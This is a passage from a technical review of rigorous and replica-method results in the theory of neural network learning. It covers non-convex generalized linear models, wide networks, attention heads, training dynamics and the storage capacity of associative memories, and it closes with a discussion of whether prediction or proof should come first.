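Without convexity, Gordon's inequality still gives a lower bound on the smallest loss, but not the matching upper bound. Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025) found a way to supply it in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*. They solve the low-dimensional comparison problem and use the solution to set up a message-passing algorithm. If the algorithm converges, the weights it reaches have the loss given by Gordon's bound, so no other weights can do better in the limit.

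The iteration converges if small disturbances shrink in mean square from one step to the next. This stability condition is the de Almeida–Thouless condition for this model. It is not enough in mixed $p$-spin models, but here Gordon's inequality has already excluded anything below the symmetric value.

The theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs, either bounded weights or a penalty that grows at least quadratically, and a regularity condition. Under this condition, the weights and predictions that best balance a low penalty against a small move from a starting point must depend smoothly enough on that point. The algorithm starts from a vector correlated with the teacher, which a real student does not have. The proof therefore gives the value of the best minimum but does not show that training can find it.

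The formula has been applied to data in which some labels are wildly wrong. Statisticians often use Huber's loss for such data, which is convex and grows linearly for large errors. Tukey's loss is not convex, but it levels off, so an extreme outlier hardly affects the fit. In the contaminated-data model that Vilucchio and colleagues study, the formula predicts a lower error for Tukey's loss than for Huber's when each is optimally tuned, and simulations match this prediction. To apply the theorem, they had to add a small growing term to Tukey's loss, and they left a rigorous treatment of the tuning for later.

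They also considered a negative penalty, which rewards large weights. The loss then has no lowest value, but if the penalty is only mildly negative, the loss still has a local minimum at a weight vector of moderate length. In simulations with 1,000 weights, gradient descent reached this minimum when it started from short vectors and diverged when it started from long ones.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

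Apart from the kernel results, these theorems assume the proportional limit and cover training of either one layer or a fixed number of hidden units. Most also assume Gaussian inputs, but later work has relaxed this assumption more than the others. The Bayes-optimal theorem already allows inputs with any independent entries that have suitable moments. Montanari and Saeed proved in 2022 that, for many losses, the training error depends only on the mean and covariance of the inputs if every relevant weighted sum of an input's entries is close to Gaussian. Random features of Gaussian inputs meet this condition, although their entries are neither Gaussian nor independent.

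In 2021 Bruno Loureiro and colleagues proved a formula for learning curves on Gaussian inputs with arbitrary covariance. They then inserted covariances measured on image datasets, and in several cases the formula matched the learning curves of regression and classification on the real images, including some where the features came from a trained network. This agreement is empirical, and they also report cases where the formula doesn't match.

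The covariance is not always enough. For example, let half of the inputs be zero vectors and the other half Gaussian vectors stretched by $\sqrt2$. The mean and covariance are those of standard Gaussian inputs, but only half of the examples carry information, so the double-descent peak moves from one example per weight to two. The weighted sums are far from Gaussian, since half of them are zero. Universality theorems for fixed features also do not apply when the first layer is trained, because the features then depend on the same examples that the output layer has to fit.

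## Wide, deep and trained networks, 2018 to 2026

The committee machine studied in 2018 has a fixed number of hidden units, however large its input. Networks used in practice have many hidden layers, often about as wide as the input, and training changes all of them. Physicists have replica formulas for some such networks, but mathematicians have proved only special cases. The formulas also describe the best possible outcome of learning, which training may not reach. Most of them assume random inputs and a random teacher.

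Wide networks are simpler in two limits. If the hidden layers have many more units than there are training examples, a Bayesian neural network behaves like a kernel method. Mathematicians have proved that if the widths and the number of examples both grow in proportion to the input dimension, even a deep network reduces to a linear model. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) study the harder case in which there are about as many examples as weights. They add that large language models operate in a similar regime, because compute-optimal training increases parameters and training tokens in equal proportion.

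### An overlap matrix that grows with the network

Let the input have dimension $N$, and let there be $K=\gamma N$ hidden units and $P=\alpha N^2$ examples. The teacher's labels are

$$y=\frac1{\sqrt K}\sum_{k=1}^Kv_k\,\sigma\Big(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt N}\Big)+\text{noise},$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, the $v_k$ are the output weights and $x$ is a Gaussian input. With $N=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=\frac12$, the hidden layer has 500,000 weights, and the overlaps between the student's hidden units and the teacher's form a table of 250,000 numbers. In the committee machine this table has a fixed size, so for large $N$ the saddle-point method can pick out the best one. Here the number of entries grows as fast as the exponent in the integral, and the method no longer applies directly.

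The calculation becomes manageable if one asks what the labels can reveal. Expand $\sigma$ in polynomials. The linear part of the label depends on only $N$ unknown numbers, and $\alpha N^2$ examples determine them completely. The quadratic part depends on the matrix

$$S=\frac1{\sqrt K}\sum_{k=1}^Kv_k\,w_kw_k^{\mathsf T},$$

which has about $N^2/2$ different entries, so the student can learn it in part. The cubic part depends on about $N^3/6$ numbers, far more than there are examples. It acts as noise unless the student finds the individual vectors $w_k$. Physicists call this specialisation, because each hidden unit of the student then aligns with one of the teacher's.

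A replica calculation must therefore track how similar the matrices $S$ of two students are. This similarity contains products of four weights, but the standard Gaussian integrals can handle only products of two.

### The quadratic network, where a proof exists

With $\sigma(z)=z^2$, the label is proportional to $x^{\mathsf T}Sx$, which is linear in $S$, so learning the network is a regression problem with about $N^2/2$ unknowns and the products $x_ix_j$ as inputs. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) uses this to predict the lowest achievable error and gives an algorithm that attains it for large $N$.

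A year later, Xu, Maillard and colleagues proved the prediction in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025). They first showed that replacing the centred matrices $xx^{\mathsf T}$ with symmetric Gaussian matrices does not change the limiting free energy. They then applied the adaptive interpolation of Barbier and Macris to the whole matrix $S$. The resulting formula has the same form as the one for a single layer, except that the function $\psi(r)$ describes recovering all of $S$, not a single weight, from $\sqrt r\,S$ plus Gaussian noise. The theorem requires noise on the output and, for a technical reason, excludes $K=N$. It also covers a simple model of learning from sequences of tokens, in which the label depends on a product of two unknown matrices.

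### Other activations and more layers

For a general activation function, Barbier and colleagues need the distribution of $S$ given how well the student's hidden units align with the teacher's. The true distribution is too complicated, so they replace it with a simpler one, though no theorem justifies the replacement. They take the distribution that $S$ has for Gaussian weights and adjust it until the average similarity between two students' matrices is right.

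The resulting formula predicts two phases. With few examples, the student learns only $S$, and its error does not depend on whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or ±1. Above a threshold in $\alpha$, its hidden units begin to specialise, starting with those with the largest output weights. In a network with two hidden layers, the first layer specialises before the second. The student can also learn part of the product of the two weight matrices before it learns either matrix.

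The quadratic network provides a check on the general equations of Barbier and colleagues. If its output weights are all equal and its other weights are Gaussian, rotating the hidden units into one another changes no label, so no amount of data can reveal the individual units. Yet when they solve the equations numerically for this network, they find specialisation to be the better solution if the hidden layer is narrower than the input. The free energy is off by at most about 1%. They cannot tell whether the error comes from the replacement step or from numerical error in an almost flat function.

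| Network, with labels from a matching random teacher | Status of the replica formula |
|---|---|
| Quadratic activation, one wide hidden layer | proved, except at $K=N$ |
| One wide hidden layer, no quadratic part in $\sigma$ (such as tanh) | conjectured exact, with a partial proof in a special case |
| One wide hidden layer, general $\sigma$ (such as ReLU) | may be only an approximation |
| Two wide hidden layers, odd $\sigma$ | may be only an approximation |
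| Three or more, $\sigma$ with no constant, linear or quadratic part | believed exact, not proved |

The condition in the last row excludes every standard activation function. It removes the products of weight matrices from different layers, whose number otherwise grows very quickly with depth.

### Attention heads

Attention layers, a main component of language models, compute weighted averages of the tokens in a sequence. Each attention head has its own rule for setting the weights. In *Attention Head Specialization* (November 2026), Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová used replicas to study how much data heads need to acquire different functions.

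In their model, each token is an $N$-dimensional Gaussian vector, and one token in each sequence also carries a signal built from a few fixed directions. The task is to output that token. Head $h$ has a trainable vector $k_h$ and gives token $X_\ell$ a weight proportional to $e^{k_h\cdot X_\ell/\sqrt N}$. The network averages the heads' outputs, and training minimises its squared error plus a penalty on large trainable weights.

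The overlap table is small here, with only four numbers for two heads and two signal directions, and $P=\alpha N$ sequences are enough to learn from. The obstacle to a proof is the non-convex loss. The theorem of Vilucchio and colleagues covers some non-convex losses, but Catteau and colleagues state that replica symmetry remains an assumption for theirs. Their equations can also have several solutions, which correspond to competing minima of the loss, and local stability alone does not show which is lowest.

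The equations predict that with little data and a weak penalty, the heads first become different by fitting noise, without finding any signal. Heads that attend to different tokens have therefore not necessarily learned anything useful. With a stronger penalty and signals of different strengths, the heads find the signals one after another as the data increase, starting with the strongest. Simulations with $N=2{,}000$, ten tokens per sequence and two heads support the equations in the cases tested.

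### Training follows a path

A replica formula describes a sample from the posterior or a minimum of the loss, but training starts from random weights and may never reach either. In simulations by Barbier and colleagues with equal output weights, the error soon reached the value predicted for a student that has not specialised, then stayed almost constant for a long time. The number of steps needed to leave this plateau grew exponentially with $N$. They saw this both with a posterior sampler and with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent. Their tests with Gaussian output weights were inconclusive.

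Dynamical mean-field theory tries to predict the whole path. It replaces a large system that evolves in time with a single typical unit in a random field whose statistics depend on the unit's own behaviour. A network of $N$ neurons with random connections, where nothing is trained, shows how this works. Suppose neuron $i$ has activity $X^i_t$ and receives the input

$$\sum_{j=1}^NJ_{ij}\,\phi(X^j_t),$$

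where the $J_{ij}$ are independent with mean 0 and variance $s^2/N$, and $\phi$ is a bounded function. The input is a sum of many small random terms, so it should be nearly Gaussian. Its covariance between two times is $s^2$ times the average of $\phi(X_t)\phi(X_{t'})$ over the neurons. For large $N$, a typical neuron should therefore obey

$$dx_t=(-x_t+U_t)\,dt+\text{noise},\qquad \mathbb E[U_tU_{t'}]=s^2\,\mathbb E[\phi(x_t)\phi(x_{t'})],$$

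with $U$ Gaussian. The covariance of $U$ depends on the behaviour of $x$, which in turn depends on $U$. To solve the equations, one guesses a covariance, simulates many copies of the single neuron, recomputes the covariance from them and repeats until it stops changing.

The argument treats the neurons as nearly independent of each other and of the couplings, which is hard to prove. This near-independence has long been proved for Gaussian couplings. In October 2026, Touboul's *Universality in Randomly Connected Neural Networks* extended the proof to other independent couplings with similarly light tails, such as random signs, on every finite time interval. The result concerns averages over the couplings, and Touboul lists several basic open questions.

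During training, the weights change and the data are the disorder. The data matrix enters twice, once in the predictions and once, transposed, in the gradient. A weight's earlier values therefore affect its later values through the data, much as a spin affects its own field in the TAP equations. This adds a memory term to the equation for a typical weight. Michael Celentano, Chen Cheng and Andrea Montanari proved such equations in 2021 for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Their proof divides time into short intervals and turns each into a step of message passing. Cédric Gerbelot and co-authors later proved the corresponding equations for stochastic gradient descent on Gaussian data.

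Because both theorems fix the training time before letting $N$ go to infinity, they can describe how a network reaches a plateau, but not how it leaves a plateau whose length grows with $N$. They also require a fixed number of hidden units, so no theorem of this kind covers the wide networks in the table above.

### Replica curves against simulations and trained networks

Barbier and colleagues assume in their calculations that the outputs of teacher and student on a new input are jointly Gaussian. They tested this at $N=300$ with a sampled student and 100,000 new inputs. The moment generating function of the joint distribution differed from the prediction by 1.5% on average. The predicted error curves were also close to the simulated points for networks with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units.

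In the simulations behind these error curves, however, the sampler started at the teacher's weights and may have stayed near them. The agreement therefore confirms the error of a specialised student but does not show that specialised students dominate the posterior. The predicted threshold depends on which of two solutions has the larger free energy, and a sampler stuck in one of them does not measure that difference.

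The experiments with Adam started from random weights. If the Nishimori identity holds for students that have not specialised, averaging $s$ independent ones gives an error of $\epsilon(1+1/s)$, where $\epsilon$ is the lowest error a student can reach without specialising. With ReLU activations, a student of the same width as the teacher levelled off at about $2\epsilon$, as a single sample would. A student with 500 hidden units, five times as many as the teacher, reached about $1.2\epsilon$, as an average of five samples would. The theory was not built to describe Adam, so its agreement with these results is more surprising than its agreement with a sampler.

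The same group replaced Gaussian inputs with images of handwritten digits, reduced to 12 by 12 pixels. With 60,000 images, $\alpha$ can reach about $60{,}000/144^2\approx2.9$. A theory that uses only the covariance of the pixels matched the measured errors except at small $\alpha$, where a few unusually strong directions in the images probably cause the discrepancy. The labels still came from a random teacher network, so the test supports the theory's treatment of realistic inputs but does not involve recognising digits.

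*Replica Theory of Spherical Boltzmann Machine Ensembles* (Tulinski, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a solvable model to study ensembles of Boltzmann machines. A Boltzmann machine with couplings $J$ gives a configuration $\sigma$ the probability $e^{-E(\sigma;J)}/Z(J)$. The couplings are sampled many times from the posterior given $M$ data points, raised to the power $1/T$, rather than fixed at the single best $J$. This distribution contains the factor $Z(J)^{-M/T}$, so its normalising constant is an average of $Z^n$ with $n=-M/T$. With 200 images and $T=1$, the calculation therefore needs $-200$ replicas.

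For 800 artificial data points in 1,000 dimensions, simulations agreed closely with the replica prediction, even though the derivation assumed that the number of points stays fixed as the dimension grows. The group could explain this agreement for data close to a low-dimensional surface. Their theory also predicts that, for test images unlike the training images, the best temperature $T$ lies between 0 and 1. An ensemble of deep image classifiers with about 300,000 parameters each, trained on 50,000 images, showed the same behaviour. But the formula does not describe these classifiers and cannot be used to calculate their best temperature.

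Catteau and colleagues' comparison with language models is also qualitative. They trained BERT-Small on different amounts of data and found that attention heads that follow grammatical relations appear over a narrow range of dataset sizes. Their theoretical model has a sharp transition too, but it does not determine how many sentences BERT-Small needs to develop these heads.

### Factual recall, from a replica prediction to a theorem

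In May 2026, a replica calculation gave an exact capacity for a simplified version of how a language model stores facts, such as which country a city belongs to. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, represent $P$ inputs by Gaussian vectors $e_\mu$ and their correct outputs by Gaussian vectors $u_\mu$, all of dimension $N$. The memory is an $N\times N$ matrix $W$. It stores all the facts if, for every input, the correct output has the highest score:

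$$u_\mu^{\mathsf T}We_\mu>u_\nu^{\mathsf T}We_\mu\qquad\text{for all }\nu\ne\mu .$$

**The prediction.** All inputs compete for the same outputs, so the constraints are strongly correlated, and even the average volume of solutions is hard to compute. The three therefore introduced a decoupled model, in which every input has its own independent set of $P$ possible outputs. A given $W$ then satisfies each constraint with probability $1/P$ and all of them with probability $e^{-P\log P}$. Since $W$ has $N^2$ entries, the natural measure of load is

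$$\alpha=\frac{P\log P}{N^2}.$$

They followed Gardner and used replicas to compute the typical logarithm of the volume of solutions, assuming replica symmetry. The predicted capacity is $\alpha=\frac12$, where the overlap of two solutions reaches 1.

Gardner's formula gives a quick way to see where this number comes from. Scale $W$ so that the scores of wrong outputs are standard Gaussian variables. The largest is then about $\sqrt{2\log P}$, and the correct score must exceed it. This resembles a perceptron with $N^2$ weights, $P$ patterns and margin $\kappa=\sqrt{2\log P}$. For large $\kappa$, Gardner's capacity is about $1/\kappa^2$ patterns per weight, so $P/N^2\approx1/(2\log P)$ and $\alpha\approx\frac12$.

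For $N=1{,}000$ this corresponds to about 46,500 facts. Hebb's rule, which adds up the products $u_\mu e_\mu^{\mathsf T}$, reaches only $\alpha=\frac18$, or about 13,200 facts. Under that rule the correct scores vary widely, and the lowest of them has to exceed the highest wrong score. The optimal matrix brings nearly all the correct scores to just above the required level.

The calculation also covers matrices of lower rank, which correspond to two linear layers with a narrow layer between them. If the rank is at most r, the capacity is half the share of the sum of a Gaussian matrix's squared singular values that comes from the r largest. The capacity is about 0.46 when r is half the full rank and about 0.31 when r is a quarter of it.

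In simulations, trained memories stored more facts than predicted. The theory attributes this excess to corrections that shrink only like $1/\log P$. For $P=1{,}000$, the quick estimate above gives about 0.6 instead of 0.5 when it uses the actual size of the largest of 1,000 Gaussian variables. Simulations of this size therefore could not confirm the value $\frac12$. They did show that the original and decoupled models behave almost identically, which supported the conjecture that both have the same capacity.

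Nicholas Barnfield and co-authors had independently conjectured the value $\frac12$ for the original model, and they proved it in a revised version of their paper. Giorlandino and colleagues built on that proof to show that, for every permitted rank, the decoupled model has a solution below the predicted capacity and none above it. The original model also has a solution below that capacity.

They had done the replica calculations without AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 generated a first version of the theorem's proof, including the part about the original model. The three then worked with Claude to check the argument and make it more readable.

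For the original model with restricted rank, nobody has proved that storage is impossible above the predicted capacity. Barnfield's argument allows outputs shared by all inputs, but it relies on convexity and so cannot use the rank limit. The newer argument uses the rank limit but requires independent outputs. The formula for the volume of solutions and the predicted distribution of singular values have also been derived only with the replica method. The predicted distribution matches simulations well, apparently with much smaller finite-size errors than the capacity.

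### Prediction first or proof first

One view is that prediction should come first and proof can follow. Giorlandino and colleagues describe the replica method as widely believed to give exact predictions, and cite many cases in which proofs later confirmed them. Mathematicians can also use the predictions to decide what to prove. Before the work of Barbier and colleagues, it was unclear which overlaps to track in wide networks. And proving a theorem about random teachers does not make the model more realistic. Someone who wants to understand trained networks may learn more from comparing an unproved formula with experiments than from waiting for its proof.

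In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay about AI research in general, Nguyen (2026) argues that deep learning has advanced mainly through reliable performance rather than scientific understanding. Neural networks are fully specified by mathematics and code, but they are so complicated that researchers usually find regularities by experiment rather than predict them. Nguyen thinks this is not enough, because without proofs and controlled experiments it is hard to know when a result will generalise or why a method works.

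Proof matters because a wrong replica calculation can look right. In the quadratic network, a calculation can be off by 1% in the free energy and still give the wrong answer about whether the hidden units specialise. A simulation that measures only the free energy could easily miss this. In the memory model with restricted rank, the set of solutions is not convex, and in such cases a replica-symmetric calculation generally gives only an upper bound on the capacity. The calculation turned out to be exact for this model, but simulations with a finite-size error of about 0.1 could not have established that.

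A proof adds little to a prediction of the error of a network of a given size, because simulations can test that prediction directly. It adds more to claims that are harder to test. For example, a failed search for weights that store more than a certain number of facts does not show that no such weights exist. Claims that one phase replaces another at a certain amount of data are also hard to test, because a sampler may need an exponentially long time to move between phases.
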